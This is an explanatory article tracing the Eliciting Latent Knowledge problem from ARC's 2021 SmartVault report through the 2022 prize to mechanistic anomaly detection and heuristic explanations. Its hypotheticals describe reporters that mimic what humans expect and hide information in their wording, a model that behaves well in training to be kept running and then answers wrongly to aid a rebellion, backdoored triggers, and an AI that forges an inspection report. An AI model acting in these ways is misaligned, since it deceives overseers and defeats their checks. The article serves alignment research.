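# Eliciting latent knowledge: from a problem on paper to experiments, 2021 to 2025

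## What problem did the 2021 report pose?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report its latent knowledge, meaning information that it uses internally but does not necessarily state in its outputs. This includes cases where humans cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems safe. Researchers have worked on it under this name since. Nearly all of the report's argument uses one example, an imaginary building.

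### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is meant to protect a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and a large set of actuators, the moving parts that can stop a thief. A human can watch the room on camera but does not know how to operate the actuators against a skilled robber, so an AI operates them.

The AI picks its plans by forecasting. A model called the predictor takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next if the vault carried out those actions. Humans judge whether the forecast videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then looks through many action sequences for one whose forecast scores well. The design is powerful because nobody needs to understand the actions themselves, but this also makes it dangerous, because the search selects for good-looking video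 whether or not the diamond is safe. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, would score just as well as one that protects it.

Christiano and his co-authors would install more cameras, but they do not want to depend on them. Extra sensors may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and people would be in a bad position if they had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. A human inspector who visits the vault is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the AI could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself.

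They look instead to the predictor. Suppose a plan puts up the screen and then lets a thief walk off with the diamond. The camera would still show an undisturbed diamond, so that is the correct forecast. A predictor that ignored the screen would wrongly forecast a theft on camera. A predictor that always forecast a diamond would get this plan right, but it would fail on every theft that the camera does record, so training on varied plans should weed it out. If a predictor is right across many plans, its calculation has to depend somewhere on whether the screen is there, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano used a more everyday example in the abstract of a talk, which Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model that forecasts the next frame of a video may work out the positions and velocities of objects along the way, though it outputs only the frame.

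If the humans could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the bad plan without learning how the theft worked.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

The reporter is the part that answers such questions. In ARC's sketch, the predictor first infers what is happening and then turns this into video. The reporter is a second output branch, or "head", that shares the first stage and answers in words. A separate tool that reads the predictor's internals could do the same job.

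A reporter needs training examples with correct answers, and humans cannot supply those for plans that would fool them. The natural first attempt is therefore to train it on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so that a person watching can follow everything it does, including any clumsy attempt to tamper with the camera. Researchers train the reporter on that person's answers and hope it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and colleagues think this could well work, because the predictor already models the scene and putting that model into words may be the simplest way to answer.

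The 2021 report raises the concern that two quite different reporters would do equally well. To describe them, it assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what and probabilities give the strength of each dependence.

The direct translator answers questions using the predictor's own variables. The predictor might track what sits at every point $(x, y, z)$ in space, while the human thinks in categories such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which of the human's categories includes that point.

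The human simulator uses much less of what the predictor has computed. It takes the actions and the forecast video, infers what a human would conclude from seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

Here are four cases, with the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | What a human would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
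| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crude drawing | An obvious drawing | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the top three rows can serve as training data, because the human is reliable only on those rows. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. If each wrong answer adds one point to the loss, both reporters score zero on these rows, so the data don't favor either one. The bottom row would separate them, but the person writing the labels would wrongly mark it "Yes". Adding it with that label would make the problem worse, because it would add a point to the direct translator's loss and none to the human simulator's.

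The human simulator can likewise copy any systematic mistake in the labels, while the direct translator cannot. Christiano and his co-authors mostly set this difficulty aside because they see several ways to reduce errors, such as penalising an answer only when a human is confident that some alternative is better, and because a method that already favoured honest reporters could tolerate a few bad labels. The tie between the two reporters is harder to deal with because it remains even when the labels are perfect. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for general readers, compares the outcome to a coin flip. Nothing in the training data rules out the human simulator, but this does not show that training would produce it.

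The example of the diamond and cameras leaves a lot unspecified, so ARC also compared the two reporters in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only the total number of live cells in each 1000-by-1000 block, and they reason about objects that behave in familiar ways, such as drifting diagonally. Suppose each reporter is asked how likely it is that a certain object will be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears at that place and time. The human simulator first reduces each history to block counts, then runs the human's reasoning on the counts. Each reporter can be written in a few lines of pseudocode, and the two programs are clearly different.

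Later work turned the worry into a theorem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the value that the AI system itself considers most probable. Honesty in this sense can come apart from truth. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy is still honest when he repeats one of the linesman's rare mistakes. The feedback in their setting comes from an evaluator, who may be a human or some other checking mechanism, and who can judge only from what the evaluator observes. They prove two results:

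- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system ends up giving the evaluator's answers in place of honest ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may still produce one that gives the evaluator's answers.

One example is a model that judges whether computer code is correct. If an engineer labels every training snippet correctly, the model may learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two answers differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

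Because the second result covers only "indifferent" methods, it leaves room for methods that favour one kind of reporter on grounds other than its answers, such as how it computes them. Most of ARC's own proposals were of this sort, as were many of the later experiments. The theorem also assumes that human and machine divide the world into the same variables, whereas ARC thought much of the difficulty lay in translating between different ones. ARC credited this translation problem to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had studied it for years as "ontology identification". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses ARC's terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" to introduce the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

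### What counts as a clear failure

ARC tests a training method by looking for a case that defeats it, so it needs a rule for when a case counts. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict how humans would answer all sorts of hypothetical questions about what the words mean.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one meets this condition. Someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years does not.
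- **The model knows better.** The best sign is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The perfect screen meets all three. A predictor that can forecast human sentences about diamonds understands the question, the diamond is clearly gone, and the forecast of an undisturbed pedestal is correct because of the screen.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not claim to have a definition of "knowledge", but it offered informal signs of it. The most useful sign for later experiments is that some feature of the model's computation varies reliably with the fact in question, and the model achieves a lower loss because of that correlation. The discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, shows one of the hard cases that remain. A reader proposed a way of matching the machine's states to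 the human's, and ARC tested it with a plan that connects the camera to a box simulating exactly what a human expects to see. The reader replied that once the box is running, the model no longer holds any latent knowledge of the difference between the box and the real room. ARC answered that the model had to reason about the tampering to predict the change from real room to box. On this view, the knowledge may be present at one moment in the model's reasoning and gone at the next, which would matter a good deal to anyone trying to read it out.

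The conditions limit the problem to what ARC calls narrow elicitation, which covers factual questions that already mean something to a human, in situations where the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. The events behind the answer can be arbitrarily strange. Cotra explained in the same discussion that a case would still count if a robber used technology no human could follow, because people understand what it means for the diamond to be gone.

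ARC made this restriction partly because all the training strategies it had considered failed on plain cases, so arguing about borderline ones would have been a distraction. ARC also thinks that narrow answers may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. If it has become unclear whether humans are alive and healthy, something has already gone badly wrong.

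One example in the report is an AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields. If you ask it whether this is the chair you sat on a minute ago, it should answer yes, even though its model contains no lasting object called a chair. But the correct answer depends on why the chair looks the same. If someone has swapped in an identical chair, "nothing has happened to it" is false.

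Narrow elicitation would not flag an advertisement chosen to shift someone's values slowly over five years, because that person would never see anything wrong. ARC had only a rough, separate idea for dealing with this kind of manipulation.

Charlie Steiner objected in the discussion that the restriction hides a difficulty, because what people mean by "the same diamond" depends on the details of how they model the world, and strong optimisation may lead to exactly the situations where those details matter. ARC replied to a related objection that one can easily construct toy worlds in which the diamond is unambiguously gone but no action available to a human would reveal this. This shows that clear failures exist, which is all ARC needed to reject bad methods, but it does not really answer Steiner's concern about what happens after a method has passed.

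### The tools of the later experiments

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the network's weights are set by training and then stay fixed. A test for latent knowledge about a particular scene would therefore examine the activations.

In the easiest case that Christiano and colleagues consider, a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and one can just read that neuron. They doubt that the hard cases will be like this, since a human concept may correspond to a very complicated function of the network's internals. Even in the easy case, a neuron that seems to track the diamond might instead track whether a human would *think* the diamond is there.

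ARC's first attempt at a reporter relied on fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on new examples and so changing its weights. A probe leaves the network as it is. It is a small classifier that takes the activations as its input and learns to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. Most probes are linear. If the activations are $h_1, \dots, h_n$, a linear probe computes the score

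$$s = w_1 h_1 + \dots + w_n h_n + b$$

and training chooses the numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and $b$ so that true statements score higher than false ones. The $w$'s together pick out a direction in the space of possible activations.

A linear probe could act as a human simulator even though it is far too simple to compute what a human would believe on its own. A predictor that is good at forecasting people may already have computed this, and the probe can pick up that signal as easily as the truth.

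Many of the later experiments score their probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *ROC and AUC* defines it as the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In an example from scikit-learn's documentation page *sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score*, two negative examples score 0.1 and 0.4, and two positive examples score 0.35 and 0.8. The positive example scores higher in three of the four possible positive-negative pairs, all except 0.35 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 0.75.

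A reporter's AUROC depends on which examples are in the test set. In the SmartVault table, "Yes" can be scored as 1 and "No" as 0, with a diamond that is really there as the positive case. Both reporters then have an AUROC of 1 on the three rows that humans can check. On a test set containing only untouched diamonds and thefts behind perfect screens, the direct translator still scores 1. The human simulator answers "Yes" every time, so every pair of a positive and a negative example is tied, and its AUROC is 0.5 because ties count as half.

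## Why did the work begin on paper, and how far did that take it?

The human simulator shows how one training method could fail. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that they couldn't think of any way to make fail, and they looked for it without training any models. They describe their procedure as a game between a builder, who proposes methods, and a breaker, who looks for ways those methods could fail. One researcher can play both roles.

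1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, an imagined world in which the strategy might fail. It covers how the predictor works inside and how humans answer questions.
3. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can dispute the case, by asking for details and looking for contradictions, or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

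Whoever loses the dispute has to try again, the breaker with a new test case or the builder with a new strategy. The researchers hoped to end up with either a strategy that looked sound on paper and was ready for testing, or a test case that defeated every strategy they could think of and made them doubt that the problem had a solution.

Both players leave most details vague, as a mathematician does with an informal proof when confident that it could be written out in full. The dispute in step 5 is meant to catch stories that prove impossible when someone fills in the details. Christiano gives an example in *My research methodology* (2021). He had imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, then noticed that this is impossible if the computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates. He changed the story to an AI that reasons roughly about some things, but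 still in terms unfamiliar to humans, and the original difficulty came back.

### Why the worst case?

The breaker does not have to show that a test case is likely. Christiano and his co-authors do not expect a real predictor to be one tidy Bayes net, but they think it could sometimes reason that way about some things. They want a method that works however the predictor represents the world.

They worry that a method may work for human-level AI but fail soon afterwards. This could happen to any method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people. Such failures may be hard to study until the danger is close, and if AI is improving quickly, there may be no time to find a replacement.

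The worst-case standard also makes research faster. It is usually easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice, and one failure is enough to reject it. Since a method has to work even in very simple imaginary worlds, researchers can do most of their thinking about those worlds. Christiano and colleagues say they can check many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

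They also require that a solution use only a little more computation than training the same AI without it. Otherwise people would have a strong incentive to build the more dangerous system, because it would take less computation.

Computer scientists also study worst cases, but usually ones they can write down completely, such as a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano accepts in *My research methodology* that his stories about the world are different, because nobody can write down every detail of them. He compares his approach to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into definitions.

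### The search for better labels

The two reporters scored the same under the first strategy, training on easy cases. In the next three strategies, the builder tries to get correct labels for cases that would fool a person watching the video.

One way is to let a trusted human operate the SmartVault, try to trick the observers, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

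The breaker replies with a more thorough human simulator. It works out what a person would conclude after checking for all 100 flaws, so it catches flaw 9. It misses a trick only if the predictor missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the two reporters are tied again. They would differ if a stronger AI used something that no human knows, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

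The builder therefore tries to teach humans more. AI assistants could run experiments, suggest hypotheses and explain what they find. Whether anyone can train such assistants safely is a large question in itself. Proposals for doing so include debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks hard tasks into parts small enough for people to check. Christiano and his co-authors assume that some such method works, because their objection would remain even if it did.

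The objection is that people may not be able to learn what the predictor knows, in steps they understand, with a similar amount of computation. The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, the automatic process that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. The 2021 report gives the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train. If the available computation runs out before the humans have caught up with the predictor, a reporter can simulate these better-informed humans and still miss tampering that only the predictor understands. This counterexample depends on a guess about how much computation is needed. The builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, but the report leaves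 open how to show this.

The last of these strategies, imitative generalization, applies gradient descent to the human's picture of the world. A program searches through possible changes to the human's Bayes net, estimates how well a person would predict the video after making each change, and keeps the best one. The person then uses the improved net to operate the vault and label the results. Ideally, the new net adds facts about transistors while keeping the nodes for "diamond" and "robber". But in the worst case, the net that predicts best has no such nodes, and a person using it could predict the video very well and still not know how to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

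### Ontology mismatch

An ontology, in this sense, is the set of concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world. In physics, a mismatch might mean that humans think in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of atoms. The AI could also use higher-level concepts than humans do. It might predict society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues were most worried about messier cases that fit neither description. They pointed out that people could recognize some of the computations inside the large language models of the time but could not make sense of many others.

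Translation may still be possible despite a mismatch. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us their code. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover it ourselves, but we might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to people and chairs, and the right match might be obvious once we saw it. If researchers could say exactly what makes a match right, they could train a reporter to find it. They did not know how to specify this for an arbitrary model, and a search for any match that fits the labels might return a human simulator.

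So three rounds of better data had led back to the original problem. Christiano and his co-authors were also unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty this problem accounts for, and said it could be 50% or 5%. For example, a predictor might train smaller models while it runs, and those could have latent knowledge too.

### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

The builder can instead judge reporters by how they compute their answers, and add a penalty, or regularizer, to the loss:

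$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda R$$

Here $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures wrong answers, $R$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training should favor the one with the smaller $R$. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

A penalty on complexity can favor the human simulator over the direct translator, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and the translator only has to say what each human concept corresponds to in the predictor. The human model has a fixed size, but the translation can get longer as the predictor gets larger. In ARC's Game of Life example, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and a pattern with ten times as many cells needs a description about ten times as long. The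 human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so the penalty favors it once the objects are large enough.

Penalizing computation time runs into a similar difficulty. The human simulator has to work through the human's reasoning to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. But in a predictor with $10^{13}$ nodes, this lookup could also be slow. The builder could respond by choosing training questions that make human reasoning very slow. Questions about an encrypted message would do this, but the predictor cannot read the message either, so the direct translator gains nothing. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer by reasoning from the video but quick to answer from what the predictor already knows. Christiano and his co-authors did not know how to produce enough of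 these, but they could not rule it out, so they had shown only that a penalty on computation time might fail. They found this idea more hopeful than the earlier ones.

### The 2022 prize

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then consisted of Christiano and Xu, invited outsiders to play the builder. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC would pay $5,000 for a strategy that survived all the counterexamples published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. It would pay $50,000 for an idea that it had not considered and that was either promising enough or needed a new idea to break. The deadline was February 15. ARC also wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to work on it. *Consider trying the ELK contest I am*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the contest as mostly a way for ARC to find researchers to hire.

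The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* confirms the figures usually quoted for the contest, 197 proposals and $274,000 in prizes. Nobody won $50,000; the 32 main prizes ranged from $5,000 to $20,000 and averaged about $7,800. There were also 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each.

The Alignment Research Center had already answered some early suggestions in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One was to install extra sensors, keep them out of the predictor's training, and show their readings to the humans who write the labels. The counterexample is a human simulator that guesses where the sensors are, predicts their readings, and works out what a human would conclude from all of them. Another suggestion was to have an AI design an experiment that would expose tampering. But an AI free to design experiments could also tamper with an untouched vault to make it look suspicious.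 One could count the steps needed to produce something suspicious and distrust vaults that need few. The most heavily disguised vault might then look the safest, because undoing the disguise would take longer than faking evidence of tampering from scratch.

The largest group of prizewinners wanted to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might, for instance, try to reconstruct the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should help because they carry information about what is really happening. However, a reporter can hide information in its choice of words while still telling humans what they expect to hear. Short, fixed answers and consistency checks make this harder. But what the humans see usually leaves many details open, especially when they suspect tampering, and a reporter could hide information in its answers about those details.

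Sam Marks, who received $20,000 in the first round according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, proposed that a reporter's answers should not change abruptly when the world has barely changed. In a series of ten thefts, for example, a fake screen might take one second to go up in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth theft it goes up between two frames. The direct translator would output "stolen" every time, while the human simulator would switch to "safe" on the tenth. Penalizing that switch requires measuring how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is how much the predictor's activations have changed. But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where the small change of adding "not" can describe a very different world. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly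 too.

Several winners tried to limit how much of the predictor a reporter reads. The direct translator needs the diamond's location, which the predictor may work out before it finishes the video, while the human simulator needs what the video shows. The 2021 report already had a counterexample to a similar idea. In it, a robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond from then on, and then takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. The robber's control of the camera settles what the humans will believe before it is settled whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops reading at that point to save effort would answer "safe".

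Others proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, and adjusting the reporter a little each time. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common hope among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because it needs only small updates. The approach may fail if a predictor starts making predictions in a different way, such as by tracking whole moving patterns in the Game of Life instead of cells. The direct translator would then need a completely new translation, and it might be simpler to add a human simulator for the new part. The reporter would then be honest about only part of the predictor's knowledge.

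About 90% of the submissions fell into the main families, and ARC had a counterexample for each family. It announced no full solution. Some ideas were new to ARC, but most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. This may mean that the obvious ideas were running out, but the evidence is weak because the entrants had all started from the same report and list of counterexamples. A few of the winning ideas forced the breaker to assume more. One compressed the predictor's state before the reporter saw it, and ARC was not sure that a bad reporter could get around this with a realistic amount of computation.

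### The end of 2022

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano personally gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance that major progress would change their picture of the problem within a year.

The year ended with neither a solution nor a test case that ruled one out, though the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped to be well on the way to one or the other. ARC had changed its approach and was searching for what it called the "reason" for particular correlations in a model's output. An appendix to the 2021 report had already called looking for such reasons probably the most exciting approach, while admitting that it was vague. The direction was now more definite, but progress was slow. According to *Obstacles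 in ARC's agenda*, ARC still had no clear view in 2025 of how to decide which parts of a model's behavior need explaining, though its plan has since become much more concrete.

### What paper could not settle

The main objection to the Alignment Research Center's method, which the center itself raises, is that it may completely miss strategies that use important structure in realistic models. The center replies that the method lets researchers consider many ideas quickly.

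In *My research methodology*, Christiano agrees that real networks will not be as simple as the ones in his stories, but he expects capable models to do some things that resemble logical deduction or probabilistic reasoning. He thinks a method that fails on these simple kinds of thinking will probably fail on complicated ones too, since he knows of no method that works *because* a model is complicated. A larger, messier network is more likely to contain some neurons that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout.

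This is a good reason to distrust a method that has failed on a simple case, but the method might still work on the networks people actually train. Suppose these networks usually store facts in a form a linear probe can read. A breaker can always imagine a network that doesn't, so the probe would fail the game even if it worked on every model in use. Only experiments can show whether real networks have this kind of helpful structure.

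Christiano wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on at the same time. He put the chance at perhaps 50% that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered. Even a method that looked right on paper would need measurements. An argument might show that a safe system costs only a limited amount more to train, but it would matter a great deal whether it cost 1.01 times as much or 101 times. Experiments might also reveal failures that nobody had imagined, or facts that make the problem easier. He expected the practical work to end up far larger than the theoretical work, even if the theory went very well.

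In an appendix, the 2021 report also describes what Christiano and colleagues would do if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, with different penalties and different sources of data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. If a reporter raises an alarm that a human would not have raised, it is probably not just imitating humans. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other. Christiano and colleagues thought the approach could plausibly work for a straightforward ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to run learning or planning processes of their own.

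## Why did the authors of the problem turn to explaining neural networks?

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) November 2022 paper *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a way to catch the perfect screen without a reporter. People start with cases where they can trust that the diamond is safe, and work out why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in those cases. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of a diamond, they check whether the same explanation covers it. If it doesn't, they can reject the plan without finding out how the theft would work. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

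### The normal reason for a diamond

A video of a diamond sitting still is a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels have to show the same stone from several camera angles and from one moment to the next. The predictor forecasts this pattern partly because training made its forecasts match reality, where diamonds stay put. But this explanation doesn't help detect a theft, because training also explains why the predictor correctly forecasts the picture when a screen shows a perfect image of the diamond. ARC wants an explanation in terms of the network's weights and inputs that shows how this particular calculation produces the pattern.

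Suppose the predictor simulates physics. The explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms, and that the arrangement hardly changes between frames, so the image hardly changes either. The Alignment Research Center considers several thefts that would leave the video looking the same:

- **A fake.** The robber swaps the diamond between two frames. The image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, although the atoms did not stay where they were.
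- **Tampered cameras.** The pictures no longer come from light that has bounced off the diamond.
- **A replica that is exact down to the last atom.** Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them. Here there was an enormous disturbance, and someone had engineered it to leave an identical arrangement behind.

The normal explanation fails in all of these cases. ARC suspects that if someone stole the diamond, it could not still appear on camera for the normal reason, and that one could plausibly define "not stealing the diamond" as leaving that reason intact.

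In the general version, $f(x)$ is a number that describes the model's output on an input $x$, such as whether the forecast shows a safe diamond. On the trusted data it varies around an average, $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, researchers want to know how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on the trusted data. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. Here an input can look perfectly ordinary while the model processes it in a new way, and a strange input can be harmless if the model processes it as usual. Other researchers have since tested detectors of this kind on real networks.

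This approach avoids two difficulties of the 2021 strategies. It doesn't train a network to answer questions, so training cannot produce a human simulator. It also doesn't require finding the human concept "diamond" among the predictor's concepts, because the trusted examples identify the relevant mechanism whatever those concepts are.

In return, people learn much less. They get a warning that doesn't explain what happened and may be false. If a guard takes the diamond out, polishes it and puts it back between two camera frames, the normal explanation fails even though the diamond is safe. The method also needs a set of trusted examples in which the diamond really is there every time.

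ARC hoped that the same method would catch a model that deceives its developers. In its example, a model whose goal is to produce paperclips predicts videos accurately during training in order to be kept running. After deployment, it gives some wrong answers on purpose to help a robot rebellion. The model uses the same knowledge of the world in both cases, but its answers vary in training because its beliefs vary, and after deployment because of its strategy, so a detector might be able to tell the two apart.

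### Explanations that fall short of proof

All this requires a definition of "explanation" precise enough for a computer to find explanations and check whether they still apply. ARC did not expect anyone to prove from a large predictor's weights that it will forecast a diamond staying in place. Running the predictor many times would show that it usually forecasts a diamond, but not why. ARC therefore wanted something between a proof and an experiment, which it calls a heuristic explanation. This is an argument from a network's weights to a prediction of its behavior. It need not be rigorous and can be revised in light of a better argument. ARC thought that causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, might also work.

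Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, base such arguments on the rule that two quantities should be treated as independent until someone gives a reason not to. Mathematicians already reason this way informally, and the paper credits Terence Tao with stating the rule in nearly the same form. Vaintrob (2025), in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, gives the example of estimating what fraction of whole numbers are divisible by both 4 and 6. If the two properties were independent, the fraction would be $\frac14 \times \frac16 = \frac1{24}$. But all multiples of 4 and all multiples of 6 are even. Half of all numbers are even, and of those, half are multiples of 4 and a third are multiples of 6. Treating the two properties as independent among even numbers gives $\frac12 \times \frac12 \times \frac13 = \frac1{12}$, which is correct.

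Something similar works for neural networks. Many networks use the function $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is

$$\int_0^\infty x\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

One could also draw 100 random values of $x$ and average the outputs. The output has a variance of $\frac12 - \frac1{2\pi} \approx 0.341$. Its standard deviation is about 0.584, so the average of 100 samples has a standard error of $0.584/\sqrt{100} \approx 0.058$. Reducing this to 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples.

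That calculation is exact, but exact calculation soon becomes impractical in a larger network. If we feed the difference between two such outputs, $a$ and $b$, each with its own independent normal input, into the same function, the average of $\max(0, a-b)$ is $\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.282$. An estimator that tracks only the mean and variance of $a-b$, which are 0 and 0.682, and treats the difference as normal gives $\sqrt{0.682} \times 0.399 \approx 0.329$. This is too high by 0.047, nearly as large as the standard error of an average over 100 samples, 0.051.

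The estimate is off because $a-b$ is not normally distributed, since it is exactly zero a quarter of the time. Tracking more statistics can reduce the error. ARC uses a method called cumulant propagation, which carries cumulants from layer to layer. Cumulants are a sequence of statistics that begins with the mean and the variance.

Christiano and colleagues list properties a good estimator should have and report that no existing candidate has all of them. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can allow sensible uses of the presumption of independence without also allowing spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. If an estimator can predict that its estimates will be 0.05 too high, it should already have lowered them by that amount.

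At the end of 2022, ARC was devoting about a third of its research to defining explanations and another third to using them to detect anomalies. It still had to find explanations for the behavior of real models, and thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible under any plan.

### From strange reasons to rare failures

Some network behaviors have several possible explanations, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needed a way to compare them. Its proposal, surprise accounting, adds how surprising the behavior remains given the explanation to how surprising the explanation itself is. Consider a circuit with four yes-or-no inputs that outputs "yes" on all 16 combinations. If each output were a coin flip, the chance of this would be 1 in $2^{16}$, or 16 bits of surprise. Once someone notices that the last step of the circuit computes "A or not A", the outputs are no longer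 surprising, and only the few bits for the presence of that step remain. Jacob Hilton's October 2024 survey, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, describes surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details.

ARC also studied backdoors, hidden faults that an attacker inserts so that a model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. A model with a backdoor resembles one that behaves well until it has an opportunity to take over. In the game ARC had proposed in 2022, a defender has to recognize the trigger when it arrives. In the hardest version, the defender must commit to a method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. Winning that version would be strong evidence that people can tell apart different mechanisms inside one model.

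Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that studying a finished network can always reveal how it works. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings like this, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore proposes to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. This requires access to the whole training run. If a company only adds further training to a model it built years earlier, the record may start too late.

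By 2024 ARC had a second use for explanations. Besides checking whether one output came about for the normal reason, researchers could use them to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Sampling estimates this poorly when the behavior is rare, because the samples may not include it. In the earlier example, suppose the normally distributed input has a mean of −3 instead of 0. The output of $\max(0, x)$ is then positive only about once in 740 tries, and 100 samples have an 87% chance of all being zero. Someone who knows the formula can still calculate the average output, which is about 0.0004.

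In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers today might never see the bad behavior, but it could become common once the inputs change.

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center tested low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of very rare outputs, on small language models with one to four layers. It reports that the method inspired by heuristic explanations beat naive sampling but did not beat methods that search for inputs which produce the rare output.

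ARC notes that searching can fail in theory. For example, a practical search might never find a trigger that works like a random 40-bit password. Someone who understood the mechanism could still estimate from the password's length that a random input would set it off about once in a trillion tries. The experiment did not show that ARC's method could handle such a case.

### The no-coincidence principle

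Heuristic explanations can meet ARC's worst-case standard only if every behavior a network could have has an explanation. ARC connects this to what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

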